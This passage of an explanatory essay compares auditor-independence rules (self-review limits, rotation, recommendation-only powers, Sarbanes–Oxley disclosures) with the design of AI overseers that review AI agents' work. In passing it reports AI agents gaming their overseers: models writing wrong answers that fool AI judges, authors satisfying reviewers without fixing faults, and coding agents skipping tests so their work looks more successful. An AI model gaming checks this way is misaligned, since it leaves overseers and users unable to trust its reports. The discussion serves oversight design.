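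*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) is the most relevant study for AI overseers because it separates the fees by type of service. It found no consistent link between restatements, in which a company admits that its earlier accounts were wrong, and fees for designing financial systems or doing internal audit work, two services in which auditors may later have to check their own work. Companies that bought tax services had fewer restatements, while those that paid for unclassified services had more.

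The evidence that self-review harms audits is therefore weaker than the strict rules suggest. None of these studies assigned services at random, so companies with messy accounts may have bought more help. Auditors who provide a service may also learn something about the company that improves the audit, which could hide any harm. Since 2002, the ban has removed most of the cases that would show what happens when US auditors design the systems they audit. The SEC also wants auditors to be independent in appearance as well as in fact, and this reason for the rule doesn't depend on measured harm.

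An AI overseer doesn't receive fees from the system it checks, so the financial temptation in these studies mostly doesn't apply. The overseer may still be lenient towards its own work, though the evidence that AI judges prefer their own answers is mixed.

### Auditors who are supposed to recommend

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, and recommending improvements is part of their job. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, let them write recommendations, ask management for an action plan or work out actions with management. Auditors must then confirm whether management has done what it agreed to do.

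The standards leave the decision to management. If managers accept a risk that the head of internal audit considers too high, the head of internal audit takes the matter to senior management and, if necessary, to the board, but isn't responsible for resolving it. The standards also presume that auditors are less objective when they assess an activity they were responsible for within the previous 12 months. Somebody who ran the shop's refunds department would have to wait a year before auditing it. Advising the department on how to improve refunds doesn't trigger the same presumption, although the head of internal audit has to check that earlier advice won't compromise a later audit.

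The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, also makes recommendations but can't order agencies to follow them. An agency can comment on a draft report, and the law requires its head to tell Congress in writing what the agency will do about each recommendation. GAO tracks what share of its recommendations agencies carry out within four years. In fiscal year 2023 it reported 75%, against a target of 80%.

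This shows that an overseer can have a large influence without the power to impose changes. The three-quarters figure doesn't measure how good the recommendations were, though. GAO itself decides when to count a recommendation as carried out, and agencies may comply because Congress controls their budgets. An overseer can also raise the figure by recommending only easy changes, just as code reviewers can raise their acceptance rates.

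Both kinds of auditor avoid responsibility for the result by leaving the choice and the work to somebody else. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* also let auditors provide other services to an organisation they audit only if it has somebody with enough skill, knowledge or experience to oversee the service. Otherwise the organisation would approve whatever the auditors gave it, and the auditors would in practice be making the decisions. An AI overseer would likewise be making the decisions if the author accepted its every suggestion without checking it.

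### Which safeguards carry over to AI?

Auditors, like AI overseers, know less than those they check. Managers know which customers are about to leave and which figures they have exaggerated. But auditors mostly lack information rather than ability, and they can usually follow the accounting once management hands over the documents. An overseer that can't follow a stronger model's reasoning gains much less from seeing all of it.

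Several safeguards have a fairly direct counterpart:

| Safeguard in auditing | Counterpart for an AI overseer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Management makes the corrections and the auditor checks them | The author revises and the overseer reviews the revision | The author may learn to satisfy the overseer without fixing the fault |
| Nobody audits figures they prepared | A different model or person reviews any fix the overseer wrote | Similar models may share the same mistakes |
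| The auditor develops an independent expectation | The overseer works out a private answer, or limits on acceptable answers | The overseer must be good enough at the task |
| The auditor examines later events | The developer tracks how accepted work performs | The evidence comes too late for an irreversible action |
| The lead partner changes after five years | The developer changes the overseer from time to time | The new overseer may have the same weaknesses |

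The second row is the closest counterpart to the self-review rules. The Qwen team's grading agent repaired programs and then graded them, which is what these rules forbid. Having a separate copy of the same model grade the repaired programs would comply with the wording of a rule against self-review but do little to serve its purpose, because two copies can make the same mistake.

Rotation has a similar weakness. Sarbanes–Oxley bars the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit from serving the same company for more than five years in a row. Their replacements are different people from the same firm. With AI judges, however, the wrong answers that Zhou's model learned to write for one judge often convinced judges from other developers too. Replacing an AI overseer therefore helps only if the new one notices things the old one missed.

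AI overseers could more easily copy the way auditors look for bias across many decisions. A coding agent may make hundreds of choices that are each defensible, such as skipping a slow test or treating a warning as harmless. An overseer that judges them one at a time would approve them all, but a record of the choices might show that nearly all of them made the agent's work look more successful. To run this check, the overseer needs a reasonable idea of what an honest agent would choose, but it doesn't need to write better code than the agent.

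Section 204 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires auditors to tell the audit committee about any alternative accounting treatments they discussed with management, which prepares the accounts. They must explain the consequences of using those treatments and say which treatment they prefer. An AI overseer could likewise tell the user, as well as the author, that a simpler design would have worked. This would keep the author from hiding the suggestion without letting the overseer impose it, though the user would have to spend time checking a second proposal, as Meta's reviewers did.

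AI overseers have no close counterpart to the legal support that auditors receive. The law forbids executives to mislead auditors, and false accounts can send an executive to prison. An auditor can be sued or barred from the profession for careless work. Developers can retrain a model, restrict it or switch it off, but nobody knows whether that prospect would encourage honesty in a model as the threat of prison does in an executive. The developer can be held liable for the harm a model does, which gives people a reason to choose a careful overseer but doesn't make the overseer better at its job.

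Auditors also have weeks to ask for documents, question staff and wait for later events, and they can refuse to sign until they have what they need. A reviewer of finished code can sometimes do the same. An overseer that approves actions live often has only seconds, so it can use these methods only if the developer lets it delay the action. Its closest equivalent to an auditor's disclaimer of opinion is rejecting a request for lack of evidence.
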